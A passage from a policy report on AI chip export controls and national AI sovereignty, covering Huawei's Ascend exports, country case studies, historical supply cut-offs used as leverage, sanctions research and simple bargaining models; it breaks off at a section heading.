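Huawei is the most obvious alternative to Nvidia, and in 2026 it began to look for customers abroad. In June it was only considering installing its Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). In September it was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). On November 30 it opened a computing service based on its Ascend 950 chips to customers outside China (TechNode, *Huawei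 Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026).

A customer that rents computing power from Huawei's cloud escapes Washington's control over its supply, but Huawei can suspend the account as easily as an American company could, and Beijing can tell it to. A government that uses both an American and a Chinese cloud is better protected than one that moves entirely to Huawei.

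Huawei may not have many chips to spare for export. Its chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is Huawei's own estimate, but strong sales at home could leave fewer chips for other countries. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Chinese factories would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026, or about 3% of the computing power the world already had in January. Huawei's chips also still trail Nvidia's best, according to the Straits Times. Huawei's next two models are due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

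American rules can also apply to buyers of Huawei's chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend 910 chips without permission could violate the EAR, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of the rules on American technology. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

Buyers who want to avoid both countries have few options. Designers in Europe, Israel, South Korea and Japan make accelerators, but the US foreign direct product rule normally covers the most powerful ones. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they could identify. A non-American chip would protect a country against Nvidia's prices or delays, but it would protect against US controls only if it was too weak for them to cover, or if the designer's government was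 prepared to help defy them.

### The layered strategy and its limits

Since no single measure is enough, Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments combine several: negotiating guarantees of access, running their own inference, storing open-weight models, sharing computing with neighbours, training people and keeping up ordinary cyber security. They estimate that a domestic inference system for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a national model would cost less than $10 million, and testing models and training specialists would cost tens of millions a year.

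They advise most countries not to try to train leading models. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a government that caught up once would have to spend far more the next year to keep up. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, also considers full sovereignty unrealistic for most nations, but doesn't think this forces them to depend on the United States or China.

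The strategy works better against the loss of hosted models than against the loss of chips. A domestic inference system solves the problem that Anthropic's customers had in June 2026, but it will usually run on American accelerators, so the country is still exposed to the slower problem of losing access to chips. Even with the proposed guarantees, BIS could revoke a licence without notice, and a promise from one administration may not bind the next.

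Sharing computing power is attractive for small states that can't afford much alone. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that pooled computing could be the minimum a group needs to make its dependence reversible. But a shared machine has to be in someone's country, and in a crisis every member would want to use it at once. The chips would probably still be American. The EU plans four or five sites with about 100,000 accelerators each, all imported.

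How much dependence to accept is partly a question of how likely a cut-off seems. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put this in a simple model. A country chooses its openness *O*, from 0 (complete isolation) to 1. The benefits are (1 − α) × *g* × ln(1 + *kO*), which grow more slowly as openness increases. The risks are λ*pO*, which grow steadily. Here α is the weight the country puts on sovereignty, *g* and *k* describe the gains from openness, *p* is exposure and λ is sensitivity to risk. The best choice is where one more step of openness adds as much risk as benefit:

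O = (1 − α)g ÷ (λp) − 1/k

Suppose *k* is 4 and the first term is 1, so the country chooses an openness of 0.75. If it then becomes twice as sensitive to risk, the first term halves and the best choice drops to 0.25. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a sudden cut-off doesn't behave like a steadily growing loss. Still, the model helps explain why one frightening incident could change a government's purchasing so much. CNAS (2026) reports that many countries are already hedging in case Washington uses their dependence as leverage.

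### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is very exposed to a cut-off in new chips, despite having money, its own Falcon models and some of the world's largest AI plans. The 35,000 GB300 chips that G42 may buy would draw about 60 megawatts, assuming roughly 120 kilowatts per rack of 72. That is a little over 1% of the power planned for the UAE's five-gigawatt campus. Other buyers have chips too, but most of the campus depends on future American licences.

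An American company also runs an important part of the UAE's existing AI infrastructure. Abu Dhabi's government bought a "sovereign" cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and CNAS lists Oracle as the cloud's operator. The data stay in the emirate, but Oracle has to obey US government orders. Abu Dhabi wants to be the world's first "fully AI-native government by 2027", so more public services could come to depend on that cloud.

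The UAE could reduce its exposure by having G42 take over more of the operation and by moving essential services onto chips it owns. It can easily afford both. Buying from Huawei would be much riskier, because the UAE accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American chips.

### The United Kingdom

Britain is less exposed in almost every respect. It needs no licence for American accelerators, and the University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, the largest public AI supercomputer. British companies are using it to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) within a year. The government aims for a twentyfold increase by 2030, so it already has about half the capacity it planned.

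But the plan is modest, so half of it is not very much. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which are closely related to the H200. At the rate Nvidia measured for the H200, the whole machine could serve about 680 people at once running coding agents on Kimi K3. If one in 20 people with access used it at the busiest time, about 14,000 people could have access, but Britain has more than half a million civil servants. The machine could serve many more people with a smaller model or simpler tasks, but researchers already use it and would have to give it up.

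Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". That seems right for hosted models, because no amount of British spending can guarantee access to them. It is less convincing for chips, because the £750 million supercomputer planned for 2030 will probably need foreign accelerators too.

### South Africa

South Africa had four AI data centres in the Oxford study, three American-owned and one Chinese-owned, according to iAfrica. It needs no licence for ordinary purchases of accelerators, but its main weakness is that foreign companies could suspend the accounts of its banks, universities and ministries.

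Dependence may be lower than that count suggests. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned South African projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some may have local operators, but others may not have named an operator.

South Africa has started to build public computing capacity. The University of Cape Town has a grant of 71 million rand, about $4.2 million, for a shared system that should serve 100 users in its first year. At $40,000 a chip, the entire grant would buy about 105 accelerators, which could keep some research going but would not replace commercial clouds. For now, South Africa's best protection is probably to keep copies of important data and models at home and make sure essential services can move between the American and Chinese clouds. This would cost much less than building a national data centre, although each move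 would take engineers and testing.

### Russia

Russia is the only one of the four that has already lost its supply. Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and closed its Russian office that October. By then Yandex, the country's main search company, had three supercomputers with about 3,800 A100 chips in total. The largest ranked 19th in the world in November 2021.

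Russia has not lost its AI services. In 2023, more than a year after Nvidia left the country, the state-owned bank Sberbank launched its GigaChat assistant and Yandex launched its YandexGPT model. Both companies own data centres in Russia, so no foreign cloud provider could switch the services off. They also had experienced engineers and could use other countries' open-weight models. Yandex, for example, started one of its 2025 models from Alibaba's Qwen. In November 2025 Sberbank published a model of its own with 702 billion parameters.

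Russia's losses have mostly been in foreign services, people and new chips. Amazon stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers in March 2022, and Microsoft began suspending cloud products for Russian businesses two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in Russia, though some Russians reach them through intermediaries. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business and kept a data centre in Finland and about 1,300 employees. CNAS lists the parent, now called Nebius, among the companies supplying computing to other countries' sovereign AI projects.

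Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware to replace. Some still reach Russia through other countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers, some with Nvidia or AMD accelerators, for about $300 million. If every server had held as many accelerators as it could, the shipment would have contained nearly 8,900, more than twice as many as Yandex's three supercomputers.

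New data centres seem to have suffered more than existing services. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 36% of Russian projects, the highest rate of any country, compared with 12% overall. They attribute the Russian setbacks to a wide range of problems, so the figure doesn't isolate the damage done by the chip controls.

There is no reliable public count of Russia's working accelerators. Yandex's three machines and the Indian shipments would add up to fewer than 13,000, while Colossus 2, a single American site, has about 550,000 newer ones. Other Russian companies have chips too, but probably far too few to close that gap.

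## Have governments changed policy when a technology supply was cut off?

Some governments have changed policy after a cutoff, but there are few good examples, and in most of the recent ones each government was withholding something from the other. Russia did not pull out of Ukraine when it lost its supply of accelerators in 2022, but this is weak evidence about leverage because the United States and its allies mainly wanted to weaken the Russian army.

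Researchers call the government that cuts off a supply the "sender" and the government it wants to influence the "target". To judge whether a cut-off changed policy, we need to know what the sender withheld, what it demanded, how long the cut-off lasted and what the target did. We also need to know whether the target would have done the same anyway, which is harder to tell because governments seldom admit to giving in, and tariffs, lobbying and other negotiations usually go on at the same time.

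### American software and engines, Chinese magnets

In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, as part of its retaliation against new American tariffs. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but China remained slow to approve exports, and the US government thought this violated the spirit of the truce, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025).

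Washington then restricted several of its own exports. On May 29 BIS sent a letter restricting sales to China by Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software. Its competitors Cadence and Siemens faced the same restriction. A Chinese state news agency estimated that the three together had more than 70% of the Chinese market (Oman Observer, *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce*, 2025). Washington also began requiring licences to export ethane, a raw material for plastics.

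BIS also suspended GE Aerospace's licences to ship engines for the C919, the first large airliner from China's state-owned COMAC. This is the part of the episode most like revoking a chip licence over an unrelated dispute, because GE already had its licences, Washington does not seem to have accused it of breaking them, and the dispute over magnets had no bearing on whether COMAC was a safe customer.

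Both sides understood the demand. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the Americans had "escalated to de-escalate", adding restrictions to trade for rare earths. Talks in London in June did not immediately ease the restrictions. Late that month, China's commerce ministry confirmed a framework in which it would review export applications and Washington would cancel its restrictions. BIS withdrew the software letter on July 2, after 34 days, according to Synopsys (2025). GE heard the next day that it could ship engines again, according to Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025).

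The American restrictions probably helped, since Chinese approvals had been slow until Washington could offer to lift them in return. But the restrictions lasted only five weeks, which was too short to do much damage. Although the C919 has no other engine, AVweb's *U.S. Resumes Sale Of Airliner Engines To China* reports that observers did not expect the interruption to affect its production schedule much. If the pressure worked, it was because Beijing expected a longer cut-off to hurt.

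Washington also gained little new. Reuters' source described the result as a return to how things stood in February or March. The United States regained a supply of magnets it had lost in April, in exchange for lifting restrictions that were only weeks old. China did not abandon any policy it had held before the quarrel.

By that standard, China did better in the autumn, when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its October limits on rare earths. The rule had a purpose of its own, so Washington gave up more than a bargaining chip. According to the White House, China would also issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and end its investigations of American chip companies (Fortune, 2025). Tariffs were part of the same settlement, so we can't tell how much of the outcome was due to the mineral controls alone.

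### The H20

BIS began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and issued the first licences in August. It cited the security risk of the chips ending up in Chinese supercomputers and made no public demand of Beijing. In *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said it could not tell whether policies like this one were meant to provide bargaining power, raise revenue or slow China down.

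Officials connected the H20 ban to a demand only afterwards. When the administration reversed the ban in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had used the H20 in the talks. But in June, Bessent had told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

The July account suited an administration that had just loosened a security control, and the order of events makes it less likely. BIS had already lifted the software and engine restrictions in return for the magnets about two weeks earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied hard against the ban and met the President shortly before the reversal, which may be enough to explain it. Neither government has published the full terms, so the H20 could still have been a delayed part of the same bargain. When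 the software ban ended, Trivium China's analysts doubted that Washington would trade away older chip controls next, though they thought Trump was more likely to do it than any other president.

China did not rush to buy the chips once it could. According to the Congressional Research Service, it raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September 2025, the agency reports, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the 2020 antitrust terms. China was also reportedly pressing the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip makers need for their own accelerators.

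Tang and Tran cite reports that officials later cautioned Chinese companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They add that the companies may want more chips than their government will let them have. A Chinese laboratory short of computing power would probably have welcomed the H20. Its government was thinking about dependence ten years ahead, and a threat to withhold the chip again would not worry officials much.

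### Taiwan and South Africa

Taiwan has made the most explicit attempt to use chips in an unrelated dispute. It has no embassy in South Africa but runs a representative office in Pretoria, the administrative capital. In 2024 the South African government asked it to move the office to Johannesburg and began treating it as a trade office. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, argued in *Taipei Liaison Office relocation mischaracterised* (2024) that this would reflect the "non-political and non-diplomatic nature of the relationship". Taiwan blamed Chinese pressure.

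On September 23, 2025, Taiwan's economics ministry announced that exporters would need approval to ship 47 products, including chips, to South Africa from late November. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) describes this as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country close to China. Two days later, Taiwan put the plan on hold because South Africa had said it wanted to talk, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The controls stopped no shipments, because the ministry had to send a notice to the Cabinet's official gazette two months before they took effect and had not yet done so.

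An offer of talks within two days looks like a quick success. But Taiwan wanted South Africa to stop downgrading the office, and on that it got almost nothing:

- By January 2026 the two sides had still not held talks on a new agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *South African lawmaker questions decision to relocate Taiwan office* (2026).
- In July, Taiwan was protesting again, this time because South Africa's online travel system listed it as "Taiwan, China", according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to protest 'Taiwan, China' name in South Africa's ETA system* (2026).
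- South African members of parliament backed the move to Johannesburg in October, according to The Rio Times' *SA MPs Back Taiwan Office Move on 14 October* (2026).
- In November the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told parliament that the move was not negotiable, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The office is still in Pretoria, but chips do not seem to be the reason. Taiwan owns the building, and Lamola said South Africa's constitutional protection of property limits the government's power to force a move.

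The threat was also small, as Taiwan had sold South Africa only about $4 million of the listed semiconductor goods in the previous year, according to another report in the Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan may have wanted an excuse to retreat, and Pretoria's offer of talks may have given it one. African Business (2025) cites reports that Taiwan's government feared a backlash that would damage confidence in TSMC, whose customers need to believe that their orders will arrive whatever their governments do.

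Taiwan has not ruled out trying again. In November 2025 its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said chip controls were among the options under assessment, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reports that chip-related exports to South Africa fell by 58% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Quiet pressure could explain the drop, but so could the loss of one or two customers, because the total is only a few million dollars.

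### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company headquartered in the Netherlands, makes cheap, basic chips that carmakers use in huge numbers, and it finishes many of them in China. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to take control of the company's most important decisions. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), the Dutch government said Nexperia's chief executive had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. For a year, Nexperia could not move parts of the business or dismiss executives without the minister's approval.

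China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The company dated the ban to October 4, according to Energy Daily, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gives October 14. Beijing considered the Dutch order unlawful and wanted it withdrawn. European carmakers soon warned of shortages.

The Dutch government reversed a policy within seven weeks of a chip cut-off when Karremans suspended his order on November 19. Taylor Wessing suggests that pressure from the car industry may have been the reason. The government said that China had already taken steps to restore supplies, and that the suspension was a response to a show of goodwill.

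The dates fit the Dutch explanation. China announced exemptions from the ban on November 1 and said on November 9 that it had taken steps to authorise exports for civilian use, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Both steps came before the Dutch suspension and followed from a deal between Beijing and Washington. But China could have withdrawn the exemptions, so the Dutch government would still have been under pressure, and it seems unlikely that Karremans would have acted so soon if China had never stopped the chip exports.

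China did not get everything it wanted. A court in Amsterdam had separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put almost all of the company's shares under a trustee's management, and the minister had no power to undo that. Supplies did not fully recover either. Nexperia said the full supply chain still needed cooperation from its Chinese units, according to Saha (2025), and a month after the suspension Taylor Wessing described deliveries as only partly resumed.

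 Still, the Dutch reversal is the clearest policy change in any of these cases.

A car factory uses up chips constantly, unlike a data centre, so a ban disrupts production as soon as the factory's stocks run out.

### Fuel for Tarapur

Nuclear fuel is a better comparison than most for a supply that needs repeated licences. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. India agreed to use only American fuel there and to allow international inspections. Each shipment needed an American export licence.

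India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. Four years later the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a grace period of about two years, the act barred nuclear exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, arguing that Washington could not rewrite a signed agreement by passing a law.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed fuel exports, rejected two applications in May 1980. President Carter overrode it. The House voted to block him, but the Senate voted by a margin of two to let the exports go ahead. The supply remained unreliable, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply.

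India also had leverage. If Washington broke the agreement, India could claim it no longer had to allow inspections at Tarapur or ask for American consent before extracting plutonium from the used fuel. Washington accepted the French arrangement largely because it kept the inspections going. Conditions on installed accelerators have the same weakness once an operator expects no more deliveries.

India never accepted inspections of all its facilities, so the cut-off did not achieve its aim. France supplied the fuel until the original agreement ran out in 1993, and China and Russia each provided some later. In 2008, after thirty years, the United States changed its own policy and persuaded the other nuclear suppliers to exempt India from the inspection requirement.

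France could replace the American fuel for India's reactors because several countries could enrich uranium and were willing to sell it. India also had time to look for a new supplier, because the dispute went on for years while the reactors ran on fuel already delivered. A country looking for a substitute for Nvidia's best chips has fewer possible suppliers.

### Accelerator licences and unrelated demands

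There seems to be no documented case of the United States withholding AI chip licences from a foreign government until that government changed a policy unrelated to the chip deal. The ban on H20 sales to China would come close if Lutnick and Bessent's later account were right. Even then, there is no public evidence that Washington told Beijing during the ban that it would allow the sales again in exchange for magnets.

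The other case that comes close involved the investments the UAE promised alongside its chip agreement of May 2025. In early October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the licences were delayed because Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its investments first. Days later, Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved some of the sales after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount.

Washington seems to have used the chips as leverage successfully here without revoking anything, but only to hold the UAE to an investment it had already agreed to make as part of their price. Making a buyer keep its side of a bargain is easier than making it change its oil policy or its vote at the United Nations.

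Such a demand may have been made in private, even though no case is documented. BIS keeps licence applications confidential, and a government that gave in would have reason to keep quiet about it.

### What the large sanctions studies count

Political scientists and economists have studied hundreds of economic sanctions, most of them unrelated to technology. The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. The 2007 edition covers 204 episodes since the First World War and rates 34% of them as at least partly successful.

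The rating multiplies two scores, each from 1 to 4. One measures how far the sender got the result it wanted, and the other how much the sanctions contributed:

success score = policy result × contribution of sanctions

A score of 9 or more counts as a success, so a case needs at least 3 for both the result and the contribution. Nexperia might just pass, with 3 for a partial result and 3 for a substantial contribution. Taiwan's threat would fail, even if it contributed a lot to the offer of talks, because South Africa did not change its policy on the office.

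The success rate was about half when the sender wanted a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30% when it wanted a major change of policy. This suggests that chip licences would work better for getting a small concession than for making a government change sides between Washington and Beijing.

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks the true success rate is far lower. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, or about 4% of all the cases. He found that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. Of the rest, eight were cases in which the target had not conceded, six were trade disputes and three were too unclear to judge.

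Pape counts sanctions as a success only if the target met a significant part of the demand and nothing else explains this more credibly. Elliott replied that this is too strict, because governments usually combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure and want to know whether the sanctions helped. Pape's test suits someone asking whether a chip cut-off could work by itself, but Elliott's question is more useful to a government that is also using tariffs and military aid.

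Hufbauer and his colleagues also try to leave out trade disputes, so the exchange of software and engines for magnets might not appear in either count. A larger database by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi includes them. It covers 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Its success rate varies a lot depending on whether negotiated settlements, in which both sides give something up, count as successes. The magnet deal was such a settlement.

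#### Threats that nobody carries out

A more basic objection is that the most effective threats never become sanctions. If a government concedes when threatened, the sender has no reason to impose sanctions, and a study of imposed sanctions leaves out the case. Suppose senders threaten 100 governments and 50 concede at once. The senders impose sanctions on the other 50, and ten of those concede later. The success rate among imposed sanctions would be 20%, although 60 of the 100 governments conceded.

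In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner studied American sanctions cases in trade, labour and environmental disputes. He found that targets often conceded at the threat stage, and that they conceded more then than after sanctions began.

But failed threats can go uncounted too. If the senders had made another 100 private threats and quietly dropped them all when the targets refused, the success rate would be 30%. Nobody knows how many threats of either kind governments have made over chip licences, so the objection is a good reason to distrust low success rates but not to assume a high one.

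### The cases compared

These cases are too few, and too different from one another, to give a success rate of their own.

| Sender and target | What the sender withheld | What it wanted | How long | What the target did | Does the cut-off explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 2025 | Chip-design software, jet engines | Magnet exports | About five weeks | Agreed to review magnet export applications | Probably in part |
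| China and US, 2025 | Rare earths, under the October limits | Relief from US controls | About a month | Suspended the Affiliates Rule | Probably in part, alongside tariffs |
| US and China, 2025 | H20 chips | No public demand | About four months | Discouraged purchases after the ban ended | No clear concession to explain |
| Taiwan and South Africa, 2025 | Nothing in the end; it announced controls on 47 products | An end to the downgrading of its office | Two days | Offered talks but kept its policy | Only the offer of talks |
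| China and the Netherlands, 2025 | Nexperia's chips | Withdrawal of the Dutch order | About five weeks, then a partial recovery | Suspended the order | Probably, alongside the US–China deal |
| US and India, from 1978 | Reactor fuel | Inspection of all nuclear facilities | Intermittent until France took over in 1982 | Refused, and used French fuel | No concession to explain |
| US and the UAE, 2025 | Approval of accelerator licences | Firm investment plans | About five months | Made its plans concrete | Probably, but the investment was part of the deal |

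## How far does control of chip supply extend as political power?

Too few cut-offs have occurred to show how much a government would concede to keep its supply of accelerators, but a simple bargaining test shows what that depends on.

### A bargaining test

Suppose Washington tells a country to change a policy or lose its supply. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off if the country refuses, *q* the chance of a cut-off even if it complies, *L* the loss from a cut-off and *C* the cost of complying. Refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Complying costs *C*, plus *q* × *L* because Washington might cut off the supply anyway. The country does better by complying if

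(p − q) × L > C

A hypothetical country plans to have 70,000 accelerators working over the next year, each worth $20,000 a year to it after costs. The concession Washington wants would cost it $300 million. It puts the chance of a cut-off at 50% if it refuses (*p*) and 10% if it complies (*q*), so complying reduces the chance by 40 percentage points. If it rents all 70,000 from American companies and can't replace them within the year, a cut-off would cost it $1.4 billion. Complying is then worth $560 million, so it gives in. If it owns 50,000 of the chips and is waiting for the other 20,000, a cut-off would at first deprive it of only those 20,000, a loss of $400 million. Complying is then worth only $160 million, so it refuses.

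| The country's position | Loss in the first year (*L*) | Most it would concede if *q* is 10% | Most it would concede if *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents all 70,000 chips | $1.4 billion | $560 million | $280 million |
| Owns 50,000 and is waiting for 20,000 | $400 million | $160 million | $80 million |

The last column shows how an unreliable supplier weakens its own threats. If the country thinks there is a 30% chance of losing its supply whatever it does, even the renter refuses. Washington would have to raise *p* to 70% for its threat to be as strong as before. If *q* were as high as *p*, the country would have no reason to concede anything, however much it needed the chips.

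Unpredictability makes a threat to cut off chips more believable, but it can also raise the chance that a government loses its chips even if it complies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The administration was loosening chip controls while Congress was trying to tighten them. A government that complied during this period could still lose its chips because of a new law or a quarrel between other countries.

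A country that owns its chips loses more each year the cut-off lasts. If it had planned to add 20,000 chips every year, it would be missing 60,000 by the third year, and its annual loss would have grown from $400 million to $1.2 billion, not counting chips that fail. But it would also have had three years to find other suppliers, and it might expect the dispute to end sooner.

The test treats a country as a single decision-maker weighing financial gains and losses. In *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), outside pressure has to work through the target's domestic politics, and the route it takes changes once the target reacts. Cloud companies might lose the chips while farmers bear the burden of the concession, so much depends on which group the government listens to. Giving in to a foreign threat is also embarrassing. The model in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*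 (2026) includes a political advantage for the threatened country that depends on the strength of the norm against yielding to coercion. This would raise *C* most for public demands, so a quiet request might work when an ultimatum would fail.

### When would Washington carry out the threat?

Once a foreign government has refused a US demand, cutting off its chip supply no longer secures the concession and still harms US interests. Washington might go ahead anyway to convince other governments that it carries out its threats, or because it already had doubts about selling the chips. If neither reason applies, the target government may reasonably suspect that the threat is a bluff.

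The most obvious cost of revoking a licence is lost sales. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Nvidia stood to lose $8 billion of sales in a single quarter because of export restrictions, but few countries buy on that scale. A cut-off costs least during a shortage, when Nvidia can sell the chips from a cancelled Indonesian order to someone else. If the surplus of servers that appeared in late 2026 continues, each lost customer will matter more.

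Most countries could not retaliate very effectively through trade in general. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, model what would happen if any two of 80 economies stopped trading with each other. In the median pair, one side would lose more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. The United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its pairs. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if they stopped trading with the United States, while the United States would lose about 1% or less.

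By this measure the United States is also stronger than China, yet Chinese controls on magnets helped push Washington to negotiate in 2025. The model represents a halt to all trade between two countries, whereas governments usually restrict a few goods that the other side can't replace. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the price of such an input may hardly matter, because it is a small part of the final product's cost. The danger is losing the input altogether. China, for example, produces almost all the world's gallium.

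Domestic lobbying also makes threats less credible. American companies operate many of the largest data centres abroad, so a chip cut-off would often harm American firms as well as the foreign government. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue outside the United States, so withdrawing their services is commercially unattractive. But commercial interests don't always prevent a withdrawal, and Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026.

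Washington's threats are most believable against countries it distrusts, because it has security reasons to withhold chips from them anyway. Those countries also have the most reason to doubt that it would keep supplying them if they complied, so *p* and *q* are both high. A close ally would expect to keep its supply whether or not it complied, so both are low. The gap between *p* and *q* is probably widest for countries in the middle, such as the Gulf states, which Washington wants as customers but does not fully trust.

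### Trade dependence and chokepoints

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a large country can encourage smaller ones to trade mostly with it, and then use their dependence to influence them. He drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. This influence depends on how easily each side could replace the other. Bhattathiripad and Veetil argue that Hirschman and most later researchers measured dependence by the volume of trade, without calculating what each country could do if the trade stopped.

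Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the idea in 2019 with "weaponised interdependence". Their main examples were financial messaging and the internet, where much of the world's traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can deny others access (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

The first part of this theory applies less well to AI chips than to hosted models. A data centre that loses its chip supplier can still answer requests with the chips it already has, whereas a bank that loses access to a payment network can't make its next payment. The panopticon effect may be more useful to Washington. American officials learn from licence applications and customer screening who is building data centres and who rents them, even if BIS never refuses a licence.

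#### Why the last few per cent matter

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that threatens to withhold inputs from others. That country can't demand more than its targets would lose by being cut off. This limit is the bargaining test with *p* at 100% and *q* at zero, so it is the most that a perfectly believable supplier could get.

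One study finds that a supplier's power grows disproportionately as it approaches complete control of an input. A supplier that controls 85% of an input leaves three times as much alternative supply as one that controls 95%, and the extra 10% could keep a medium-sized country going without the dominant supplier.

Their estimates concern trade and finance in general, and show that American power comes largely from financial services. But the argument applies well to accelerators. China's output of advanced chips is small by world standards, but Huawei could supply a country that needs 50,000 chips if it had that many to spare. A modest rise in Chinese exports could therefore weaken American leverage over small countries long before it changed who led in AI.

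A dominant country can benefit from limiting its own coercion. If other countries expect threats, they will build alternatives, even inefficient ones, and the threats will then lose their force. In the model, a binding promise of restraint keeps other countries in the dominant country's network and leaves it with more power.

#### Where the supply chain is concentrated

Akimitsu measures concentration at each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and American regulators regard any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

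| Stage | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 |

These figures suggest that chips and their inputs are much better chokepoints than models or cloud services. But the scores for models and clouds count companies, and most of the leading companies outside China are American. Even if a ministry can choose among several competing developers, one order from Washington can affect them all. The highest-scoring stages in the table are outside the United States, so Washington's control over them depends on other governments.

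### Computing power as a point of control

Researchers in "compute governance" want to use control of computing power to make AI safer. The best-known case for this is by Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024). In Akimitsu's summary, they give four reasons why computing power is unusually easy to govern. It is detectable, because large data centres are hard to hide. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, only a few companies produce it.

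Control of chip supply is strongest before the buyer has the chip. Ansari argues that export controls rely on officials being able to check, after the sale, who uses the chips and for what, but do not themselves provide a way to do this.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look at checks that governments and companies could introduce within about a year. They separate the questions of whether chips are still where they should be, whether buyers and users are legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. BIS has too few staff to do all of this, so they think the most practical methods would rely on private companies working alongside it.

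Verification also matters for bargaining, because if Washington can't tell whether a country has complied, it may cut off that country's supply because of a false rumour. Better checks would lower *q* for honest buyers, provided Washington accepted the results.

#### Belfield's carrot and stick

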